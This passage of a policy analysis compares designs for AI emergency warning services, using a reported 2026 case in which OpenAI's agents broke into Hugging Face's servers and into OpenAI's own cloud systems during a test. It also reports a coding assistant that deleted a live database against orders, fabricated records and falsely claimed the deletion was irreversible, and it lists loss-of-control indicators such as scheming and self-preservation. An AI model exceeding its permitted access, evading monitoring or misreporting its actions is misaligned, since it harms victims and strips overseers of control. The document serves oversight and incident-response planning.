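OpenAI had no such rule in force when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates from OpenAI's account. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes what OpenAI's staff had seen earlier.

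| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to suspicious activity by agents, and they let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins | No sign that any person knew |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak | Hugging Face detects it around the end of this period |
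| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still doesn't know that it is the source |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI monitor raises an alert | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI |
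| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | Everyone |

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its servers before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had conducted the whole intrusion, and that the company had detected and responded to it earlier that week. Hugging Face could not yet tell which model was behind the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It could therefore protect its own servers but couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could have done so, but didn't know it needed to.

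More damage occurred during those days of ignorance. Axios reports that on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A warning centre that read the notice on 16 July could have phoned the few developers whose agents were capable of such an attack and asked each to check its logs, which might have saved several days.

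The staff had more time after the alert of 27 June, because the main attack was still 11 days away. Detection worked that day, and so did at least part of the verification, since the staff traced the activity to agents. The failure came at the decision step, though the decision may have looked reasonable at the time. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff learned little from an alert about hacking, and most such alerts may have been harmless. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A fixed rule to end the test whenever an agent was found outside its permitted area would have spared the staff that decision, but it would also have stopped some harmless tests.

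Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a case it already knew. Thirty hours would be plenty of time to stop an evaluation if the person who received the alarm acted on it.

### What a developer can do, and how fast

A developer can **restrict access** to a model by switching it off for everyone or limiting it to a few people. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its announcement that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the attack and cut off its researchers' access. It didn't say when, so this happened between a few hours and eight days after the discovery on 20 July. This was easy because the model had no customers. Shutting off a model that runs a hospital's booking system would itself cause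 harm.

A developer can withdraw a model that is already in use, and the clearest example of how long this takes is from 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas. It began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old version and the computers to run it. A business that had built a product around a new ability would have found it harder to go back.

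Withdrawing a model is simpler before anyone depends on it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

Stopping a single training run can be quick. Business Today reports that in September OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet during training, and that a person began investigating three minutes later, while the run was still going. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then stopped the run.

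Broader pauses took longer to arrange:

- On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it said it had paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
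- By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traces this pause to the September run, whereas the Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without a government order. But each one followed an incident, so they are weak evidence that a developer would stop because of a forecast. Pausing training also doesn't affect the models customers already use, and it gives rivals time to catch up. Managers will be more willing to pause if they know their competitors have agreed to the same trigger.

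**Alerting likely victims.** OpenAI went public the day after it found its agents responsible. Smaller victims were harder to identify. On 28 July, eight days after the discovery, OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was still notifying service owners. Meeting the legal reporting deadlines would not have alerted these firms, because the reports go to officials. An alert can also help before anyone knows the cause, because a company can change its passwords without knowing who stole them.

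### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights loses the first two options. Everyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original and ask websites to take down theirs, which makes the model harder to find. But if 10,000 people have downloaded it and 99 per cent delete their copies when asked, 100 people still have one, and any of them can post it again.

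In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

Any test that might change a developer's mind about releasing an open-weight model therefore has to finish before the developer publishes the weights. If a dangerous ability comes to light later, a warning can still help software companies decide which weakness to repair first. The developer can give them a head start by letting security teams use the model for some weeks before publication. Companies can repair software in that time, but a head start would do much less against a biological threat, because a country can't build up stocks of a new vaccine in weeks.

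### What governments have planned

Companies have made nearly all the decisions so far, although the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Governments can also do things that no developer can, such as warning every hospital at once or sending police to a laboratory.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It covers how officials would find out about each one and what they could do next.

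In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, some of the developer's employees see the danger coming but don't know whom in government to call, or whether anyone would take them seriously, so their warning never reaches the government. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommend a response unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and alerts national security advisers, written plans that specify what would activate them, and regular drills. When they wrote, the government's *National Preparedness Report* did not cover risks from AI. They also want the government to make sure developers have strong protections for model weights in place before any theft, because a stolen model could leave officials with few ways to respond.

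The scenarios are invented, so they can't show how likely such emergencies are. But the proposals cost little compared with the losses they address, and a drill would quickly show whether they work. An official could call the hotline at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with a made-up report of stolen weights, then time how long it took to verify the report, reach someone with authority and get an instruction to the developer. The White House took up a small part of the proposals when it told agencies, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), to add AI to their playbooks for cyber incidents.

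China has gone further in its official plans and statements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI.

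A Chinese standards committee followed in September 2025 with a guide for companies that offer generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so a provider can decide in advance what it will do at each level, much as a power company can with the scale for solar storms. The guide divides the work into the same four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

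However, the guide is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules overall mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. To prepare for catastrophes, they want regulators to make each frontier developer publish which test results would lead it to add safeguards. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That covers the first two phases but leaves open who would do what once an AI emergency had begun.

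Europe's voluntary code of practice could give governments more time to prepare. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must estimate when their models will pass the highest risk level they have defined, so that authorities can plan. An honest estimate might give a health ministry a year to prepare for models that can help a novice with dangerous biology, rather than the few weeks between a test result and a launch. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so the ministry should aim to be ready well before the estimated date.

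### A line between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that escapes in one country can break into computers in another, where officials may mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for such cases since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the first formal talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Later that year, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The idea of a channel came up again in May 2026, after the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

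The US and Chinese governments announced the channel after a summit in Washington in late September. They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

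The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what these would be or when they would be negotiated. In late November, the two governments had agreed to the channel in principle, but there was no public sign of a threshold for using it or an office to run it.

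Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what would trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, if it went from one country to the other, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would produce more messages, but they would arrive while harm could still be prevented.

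Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. Even that might not be enough. If the victim in July had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have sent a notice before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't know. For about a week, Beijing would have seen an attack coming from America and had to guess whether the US government was behind it.

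The channel should therefore carry questions as well as notices. On the day it found the intrusion, China could have asked American officials whether an American developer was running a test that had gone wrong, and the officials could have asked a few companies within hours.

Someone also has to answer when a warning comes in. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for the AI channel. Specialists who exchange test messages every week might find it easier to keep talking in a crisis than ministers who speak only when something has gone wrong.

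## Which designs have been proposed for an AI warning service, and where might they fail?

Staff on an emergency line between two governments need a service at each end that can tell them what has happened. Of the five designs compared here, four are only proposals. The fifth, the European Union's, exists but has no staff on duty at night.

The EU has a panel of 60 independent experts who can send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous AI model. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale of warning levels. In the finder-coordinator-defender design, which the Federation of American Scientists published in 2024, people who discover a dangerous ability in an AI model report it to a central office, which tells those who can defend against it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*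 (Mehta, 2026) adds safety requirements modelled on bank regulation. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for a council of company and intelligence officials that meets weekly.

| Design | Data | Threshold | Issuer | Recipient | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel (exists) | Experts' own knowledge, hearings, company documents on request | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level | A majority of the experts | The EU's AI Office | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |
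| Warning levels 0 to 5 (proposal) | Published experiments and known incidents | Written criteria for each level | Not settled | Policymakers, companies, researchers | None |
| Finder-coordinator-defender (proposal) | Reports from people who test models | A finder considers an ability dangerous | A central office | Whoever can defend against it | Prepare a defence |
| Mehta's two layers (proposal) | The same kind of reports, plus three scores for each model | Severity of the report, level of the scores | A government office | Four working groups, and developers | Follow a prepared plan, tighten controls |
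| Easterly's council (proposal) | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities, intelligence | None fixed | The council, every week | One White House official | Decide what happens next |

### Europe's qualified alerts

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model belongs in the law's systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning about a rare and damaging event.

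The procedure is slower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, to approve an alert. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on these models, then has two weeks to act or close the case, counted only from when it has all the information it wants. If it acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the developer for changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can also lead the Commission to put a model in the systemic-risk category, which brings further duties.

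Experts who want to see a developer's documents need the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary, and the developer needs time to answer. The two official reviews alone could take four weeks, while the main part of the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week. An alert is better suited to a problem that builds up over months, such as a developer whose safeguards have fallen behind its models.

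The panel's members do not work shifts. Most of them work at universities, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but apparently without pay. Analysts on duty would therefore have to come from the AI Office, where 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock would take 11 or 12 of those 40. The office could do this, but it would have to give up much of its other work.

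Bertuzzi's (2025) *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained its full powers over developers. But the Commission didn't appoint the experts until June 2026, ten months into that year. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in late November it was still deciding what to do first.

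No alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel could have sent one privately, because the regulation doesn't require the panel's secretariat to publish alerts. The Commission can also act without an alert. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, four weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

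### From finder to defender

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. A dangerous ability in an AI model can be harder to deal with, because someone other than the developer may have to act. For example, if testers find that a model can disguise an order for dangerous DNA, the companies that make DNA have to improve their screening. Under the finder-coordinator-defender model, the testers would tell a central office, which would tell the DNA companies and the health agencies.

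Mehta applies this to the AI systems that developers use internally. Finders would report dangerous abilities, signs of loss of control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's goals. The coordinator would sort the reports by how much damage could follow, whether a breach is confirmed, and whether other developers show the same pattern. One of four working groups would then respond with measures it had agreed in advance, such as isolating a network. The groups would cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage.

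The best reason to have a coordinator is that it can compare reports from different developers. If the same trick gets past two companies' safeguards in one month, each company knows only about its own failure, and only an office that receives both reports can tell that the weakness is shared.

In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Neither can require reports today, so the scheme would start as a voluntary trial. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes a narrower coordinator, a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Treasury leads it, and its job is to coordinate the discovery and repair of software weaknesses, so there would still be no one to receive a report about DNA.

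**Buffers.** Banks with riskier loans must hold more capital. Mehta wants developers with riskier systems to accept tighter controls, such as more audits, fewer tools or a slower rollout. The main measure of risk is

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 scores 5. If its developer adds tools that raise its autonomy to 0.8 and connects it to enough other systems to raise its reach to 0.4, it scores 32. The controls would rightly tighten even though nobody has retrained the model.

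Another score adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour by a fully independent tester counts as 0.2 if the tester can only send the model questions and as 1 if the tester can examine its internals. Developers could therefore earn lighter controls by giving outsiders more access, which would give them a reason to accept embedded evaluators. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

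The risk score measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so it would not change if every developer's systems became twice as autonomous in a year. This is a flaw because the sum of these scores is supposed to reveal a build-up of risk across the industry. Mehta would add the results of dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, which should catch some of what the sum misses, but measuring autonomy on an absolute scale would be simpler.

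Developers would also have a reason to choose flattering numbers. Banks have done this with their own risk models, and the latest Basel rules don't let a bank's own risk estimate fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes a similar floor, but has not yet tested whether any of the three scores predicts trouble.

### A weekly council

Easterly argues that signs of danger are often visible before a disaster but nobody puts them together in time. She compares the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 with the intelligence reports of summer 2001, before the September 11 attacks. The council she proposes would review the week's incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. It would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do if it were true. The council would send a classified assessment to one senior White House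 official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or go to the president.

A council meeting between 16 and 20 July 2026 might have led OpenAI to trace the Hugging Face attack sooner. But with weekly meetings, the average wait after an event would be three and a half days, so the council would also need an officer on duty who could call it together early.

Officials who read an answer to her question every Monday will also learn to ignore it, because some dangerous explanation is plausible every week. The council should attach a probability to each explanation, perhaps with help from AI forecasters of the kind Abaluck proposes.

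The Trump administration has since set up a body with similar government membership, the Super Intelligence Force. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reports that it first met in mid-October 2026. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence. After the meeting he talked about foreign spies and keeping ahead of America's rivals, which is a different task from finding out whether American companies control their own AI agents.

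### When the evidence comes from the companies

Europe already requires incident reports, but they haven't given the Commission a full picture. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that she lacked an overall view. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

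The AI Act may also apply too late. Some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, so even on this reading the Commission would have to wait until a model escaped.

The EU panel's members are formally independent, since none may work for a developer, but most evidence about an unreleased model still has to come from its developer. Anonymous tips from company insiders could help. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where insiders can report to the AI Office and answer its questions without giving their names.

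The finder-coordinator-defender design benefits from accepting reports from outsiders. This helps less in Mehta's version, because hardly anyone except employees and contractors can test a system that never leaves the company. However, Mehta's working groups would be independent of the developer whose report they are handling. Easterly's council would depend on the companies most, since the people explaining an incident might work for the firm that caused it. But that firm's rivals would also be present and might ask awkward questions.

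The Institute for Security and Technology can apply its warning levels to public evidence without asking any company, but it would miss whatever stays secret. Frontier AI companies also took part in the discussions that informed the warning levels, so the levels don't entirely reflect an outsider's view.

All five designs would benefit from reports by victims, who may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did in July, and have good reason to report it.

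### Political pressure and the Gaza famine alert

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which warned of the Somali famine, shows how a respected service can come under pressure from the government that funds it. The US government created the network after the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s and pays for it through its aid agency, USAID. In late December 2024, FEWS NET published an alert that famine was likely in northern Gaza under what it called a near-total blockade. The American ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the alert irresponsible. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people were still in the area, while Lew put the number at 7,000 to 15,000. USAID asked for a retraction, and within days FEWS NET had withdrawn the alert for revision.

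USAID said it had pointed out problems with the population figures before publication and that FEWS NET had published without resolving them. Critics in aid and human-rights organisations thought the government had pressured its own experts because their finding embarrassed an ally. Both accounts may be partly right. The population matters because if the same food reaches a sixth as many people, each has six times as much. But FEWS NET could have left the alert in place with a correction and a wider range, as tsunami centres do when their first magnitude estimate is wrong. Withdrawing it left readers with no assessment while the experts checked the numbers.

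A month later the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. FEWS NET's contractors had to stop work and its website went offline, although part of the service returned later in 2025. The administration said it was checking that aid served American interests. Aid agencies said they had lost the forecasts they used to decide where food should go. The freeze covered almost all foreign aid, and there is no good evidence that the Gaza alert had anything to do with it, but it still interrupted the service because FEWS NET relied on a single funder.

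The EU panel can vote for an alert even if officials in Brussels don't want one, but the AI Office decides how to respond, and the Commission decides whether to reappoint the panel's members after two years. The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not before January. If the proceedings are delayed further, outsiders won't easily be able to tell whether the Commission is being cautious or is afraid of tariffs.

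Easterly's design is the most vulnerable because it depends entirely on one official in the White House. The withdrawal of the Gaza alert was reported in the news, but an official who ignored a classified assessment might never have to explain why.

Mehta also considers the opposite danger, a government that uses safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. The suggested protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data, review by courts, and an expiry date, so that the scheme ends unless the legislature renews it. But the expiry date would also give opponents a regular chance to close a service that had annoyed them. A new administration could also change the job of any government coordinator, including one for the simpler finder-coordinator-defender model, as happened to the American AI testing institute in 2025. A think tank that publishes warning levels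 is harder for a government to silence, but it depends on its donors.

### Levels without instructions

From 2002 to 2011, the United States used a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. It never dropped below yellow, the middle of its five colours, and most people did not know what to do differently when it rose to orange. The government replaced it with notices that describe a particular threat and have an end date.

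The scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose for loss of control could go the same way. They start from military intelligence, which distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would be a sign of danger, from an indication, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The levels run as follows:

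| Level | Main criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several products or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

An example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how hard their levels are to apply. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. It then made up more than 4,000 user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at Level 2. But they detect three indicators in it, and the criteria for Level 4 include "three or more indicators in a single case", concealment and measurable harm. They don't make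 clear whether a case has to meet all the criteria or only one, so one careful analyst could rate the event "medium" and another "severe".

The criteria also use the raw number of incidents, so the level could rise simply because companies run more agents. There is also no rule for how long a quiet period has to last before the level comes down. Basing the level on incidents per million agent-hours over the past three months would solve both problems.

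The levels table doesn't specify an action for any level, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level applied when they wrote. They plan to publish advice later on how to reduce the risk. A hospital would need a rule such as "at Level 3, agents may read patient records but not change them".

The other designs are more specific, but they also have gaps. An EU alert names a model and gives reasons, but hospitals never see it. Easterly's council would recommend concrete steps, but to only one reader. The instructions in the finder-coordinator-defender model would be only as clear as the defenders' plans. Mehta links scores to controls such as network isolation, but has not yet set the score at which each control would take effect.

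Governments have already issued one broad warning of this kind. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses was months away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) lists their advice, which included fixing faulty software, replacing old systems and limiting access to important ones. The statement is reasonable as a watch, and because such joint statements are rare, it probably got more attention than a think tank could. But it gave no probability or end date, so nobody could score it, and companies should already have been following the advice.

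### Warnings that attackers can read

Criminals would be as interested as hospitals in a notice that a model's safeguards fail on a certain kind of request. A repair can also reveal a weakness, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who receive a warning's technical details. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent with 20 recipients and over 99 per cent with 5,000 hospitals. The service should therefore give the technical details to a few specialists and write the general warning assuming that attackers will read it. Hospitals need to know which product to disconnect, but seldom how the attack works.

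The EU panel does well on this test because it sends alerts through a secure system and its members have signed confidentiality declarations. Classifying the assessments of Easterly's council would protect them, but few hospital managers have the security clearance to read them, so somebody would have to write a public version quickly. The published warning levels are too general to help an attacker.

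The finder-coordinator-defender designs carry the greatest risk, because the coordinator would hold records of every developer's weaknesses. Mehta would keep model weights and customers' data out of the reports, but the reports would still include records of successful attacks. The working groups would include staff on loan from rival companies. The coordinator would need security at least as good as the developers', and should delete attack details once the defenders no longer need them.

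### Public agency, industry body or non-profit?

A public agency can have the legal power to demand data and order a response, and hospitals already take official warnings seriously. But it is also the host most exposed to political pressure. In September 2019, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local office of the National Weather Service promptly told the public that it didn't. The office's parent agency later disowned that message, and an official review found that the disavowal broke the agency's rules on scientific integrity. The forecasters' correction had reached the public before anyone in Washington could stop it, which is a good reason to let duty staff publish warnings without prior approval.

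The case for an industry body is that companies may tell it things they would keep from a regulator. One such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. American nuclear companies went further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, setting up an institute that inspects every plant. Its confidential ratings affect what each company pays for insurance. The companies had a strong motive, since another accident at any plant could have closed them all down.

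AI developers might come to feel the same way after a bad enough accident. But an industry body depends on its members' fees, can't make outsiders join, and would find it hard to warn the public about a member's product.

An independent non-profit can publish warnings without anyone's permission. Just before midnight on 30 December 2019, ProMED, a scientific society's mailing list on disease outbreaks, alerted subscribers worldwide to the pneumonia in Wuhan, while Canada's government network sent its foreign subscribers nothing. But ProMED ran so short of money in 2023 that many of its moderators stopped work. A non-profit also can't force developers to disclose anything to it, and its largest potential donors may be people who made their money in AI.

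Mehta discusses a mixed arrangement that other researchers proposed in 2023, in which governments license private regulators that compete for developers' business. A public coordinator could collect reports from all of them. The competition is a worry because developers may prefer whichever regulator complains least.

The work could also be divided between a public office, which would hold the legal powers and run the duty desk, and a non-profit with different funders, which would publish its own assessment of the same risks. If a minister had the office's warning withdrawn, the non-profit's assessment would still be public.

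### One release, from registration to cancellation

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is about to release Tern 4, a model whose agents can log in to other companies' software. A public office runs the warning service. The office takes reports from people who find problems and passes them to people who can defend against them. It has the release data and sequential tests that vaccine monitors would want, and its duty officer is allowed to send notices without anyone else's approval.

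| Time | Step | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before launch | Larkfield registers the version, its tools, its safeguards and its expected use | **Authority** to demand all of this |
| 20 days before | Government testers try Tern 4 on copies of hospital networks | **Authority** in the US, where access is voluntary, and possibly in the EU before launch |
| 7 days before | Forecasters put the chance of a serious Tern-assisted break-in at a hospital in the first month at 1 in 200 | **Data** on how often such break-ins happen |
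| 5 days before | The office issues a watch, because the forecast is above its threshold of 1 in 500 | **Authority**: nobody has set an official threshold |
| Launch | Larkfield gives Tern 4 to 5 per cent of its customers and sends hourly counts | **Authority** to demand the counts |
| Day 3, 1 am | The counts trigger an alarm | **Data** on the normal rate |
| Day 3, 2 am | A hospital's own logs confirm an intrusion | **Authority** to see the logs if the hospital objects |
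| Day 3, 3 am | The office warns hospitals and asks Larkfield to switch off the login tool | **Data** on which hospitals are affected, and **authority** to order the switch-off |
| Day 5 | The office cancels the warning | **Data** from anyone but Larkfield that the repair works |

Parts of the registration are already law. A developer must notify the European Commission of a model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but doesn't have to announce each new tool or report daily use. The American order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days' access before release, but only to models with advanced hacking abilities and only if the developer agrees. At a House hearing that week, the subcommittee's chairman said he would watch how CISA turned such access into practical guidance for operators of critical infrastructure (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee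 on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

The watch is a request for hospitals to check their backups and practice disconnecting their booking systems, and it expires 30 days after the launch. It lists the usual chance of a break-in, 1 in 2,000, next to the new estimate. Hospitals can do both tasks in an afternoon, so the watch is worth sending even though the forecasters are mostly guessing.

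By 1 am on the third day, customers have run 100,000 sessions. Earlier versions made about five attempts to use stolen passwords per million sessions, so the office would expect an average of 0.5 attempts in 100,000. It has counted five. If the rate had not changed, the chance of five or more would be less than 1 in 5,000. The analyst on duty phones one of the hospitals involved and asks its security staff to look for intruders, without telling them what the counts show. They find an agent in the booking system. Under the American state laws, Larkfield would probably not have to report any of this yet, because nobody has been hurt.

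At 3 am the officer sends the warning to every hospital that uses the booking system, and the details of the attack to a dozen specialists. Today nobody has a list of those hospitals, so the warning would have to go to every hospital, and most would waste a night finding out that it didn't concern them.

Larkfield agrees to switch off the login tool within the hour. If it refused, the officer could do nothing more that night. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, but only after a formal procedure. The US government moved faster in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to Regan. No warning service has the right to trigger such an order.

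Larkfield repairs the faulty safeguard that afternoon and switches the tool back on for the same customers, while the hospitals stay disconnected. By the rule of three, 60,000 sessions without another attempt would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of attempts is lower than it was under the faulty safeguard. At 40,000 sessions a day, this takes a day and a half.

On the fifth day the count is still zero, and the officer sends the cancellation, telling hospitals that they can reconnect and that the watch remains in force until its original end date. That count comes from Larkfield's own monitor, which had let five attempts through before anyone acted, so the officer should ask the reconnected hospitals to report anything unusual for another week.
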